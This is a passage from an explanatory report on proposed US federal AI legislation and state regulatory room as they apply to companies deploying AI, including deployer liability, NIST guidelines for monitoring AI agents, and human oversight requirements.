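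A few other proposals could affect firms that only use AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill on liability for AI products, has a separate section on the liability of deployers, the companies that use an AI system. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for organisations on tracking and monitoring AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and for a way to challenge AI-influenced decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. None of these descriptions includes a limit on a firm's volume.

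Congress may not pass any of these proposals soon. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new opportunity to regulate AI when they take control of Congress in 2027, and that some Republicans may help them. But President Trump has opposed anything that might hold back the industry.

US states could act sooner. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing certain new duties on developers, but it expressly lets them regulate companies that use AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states may exceed. If either became law, a state could still require a licence or a reviewer ratio for firms whose agents make decisions about its residents.
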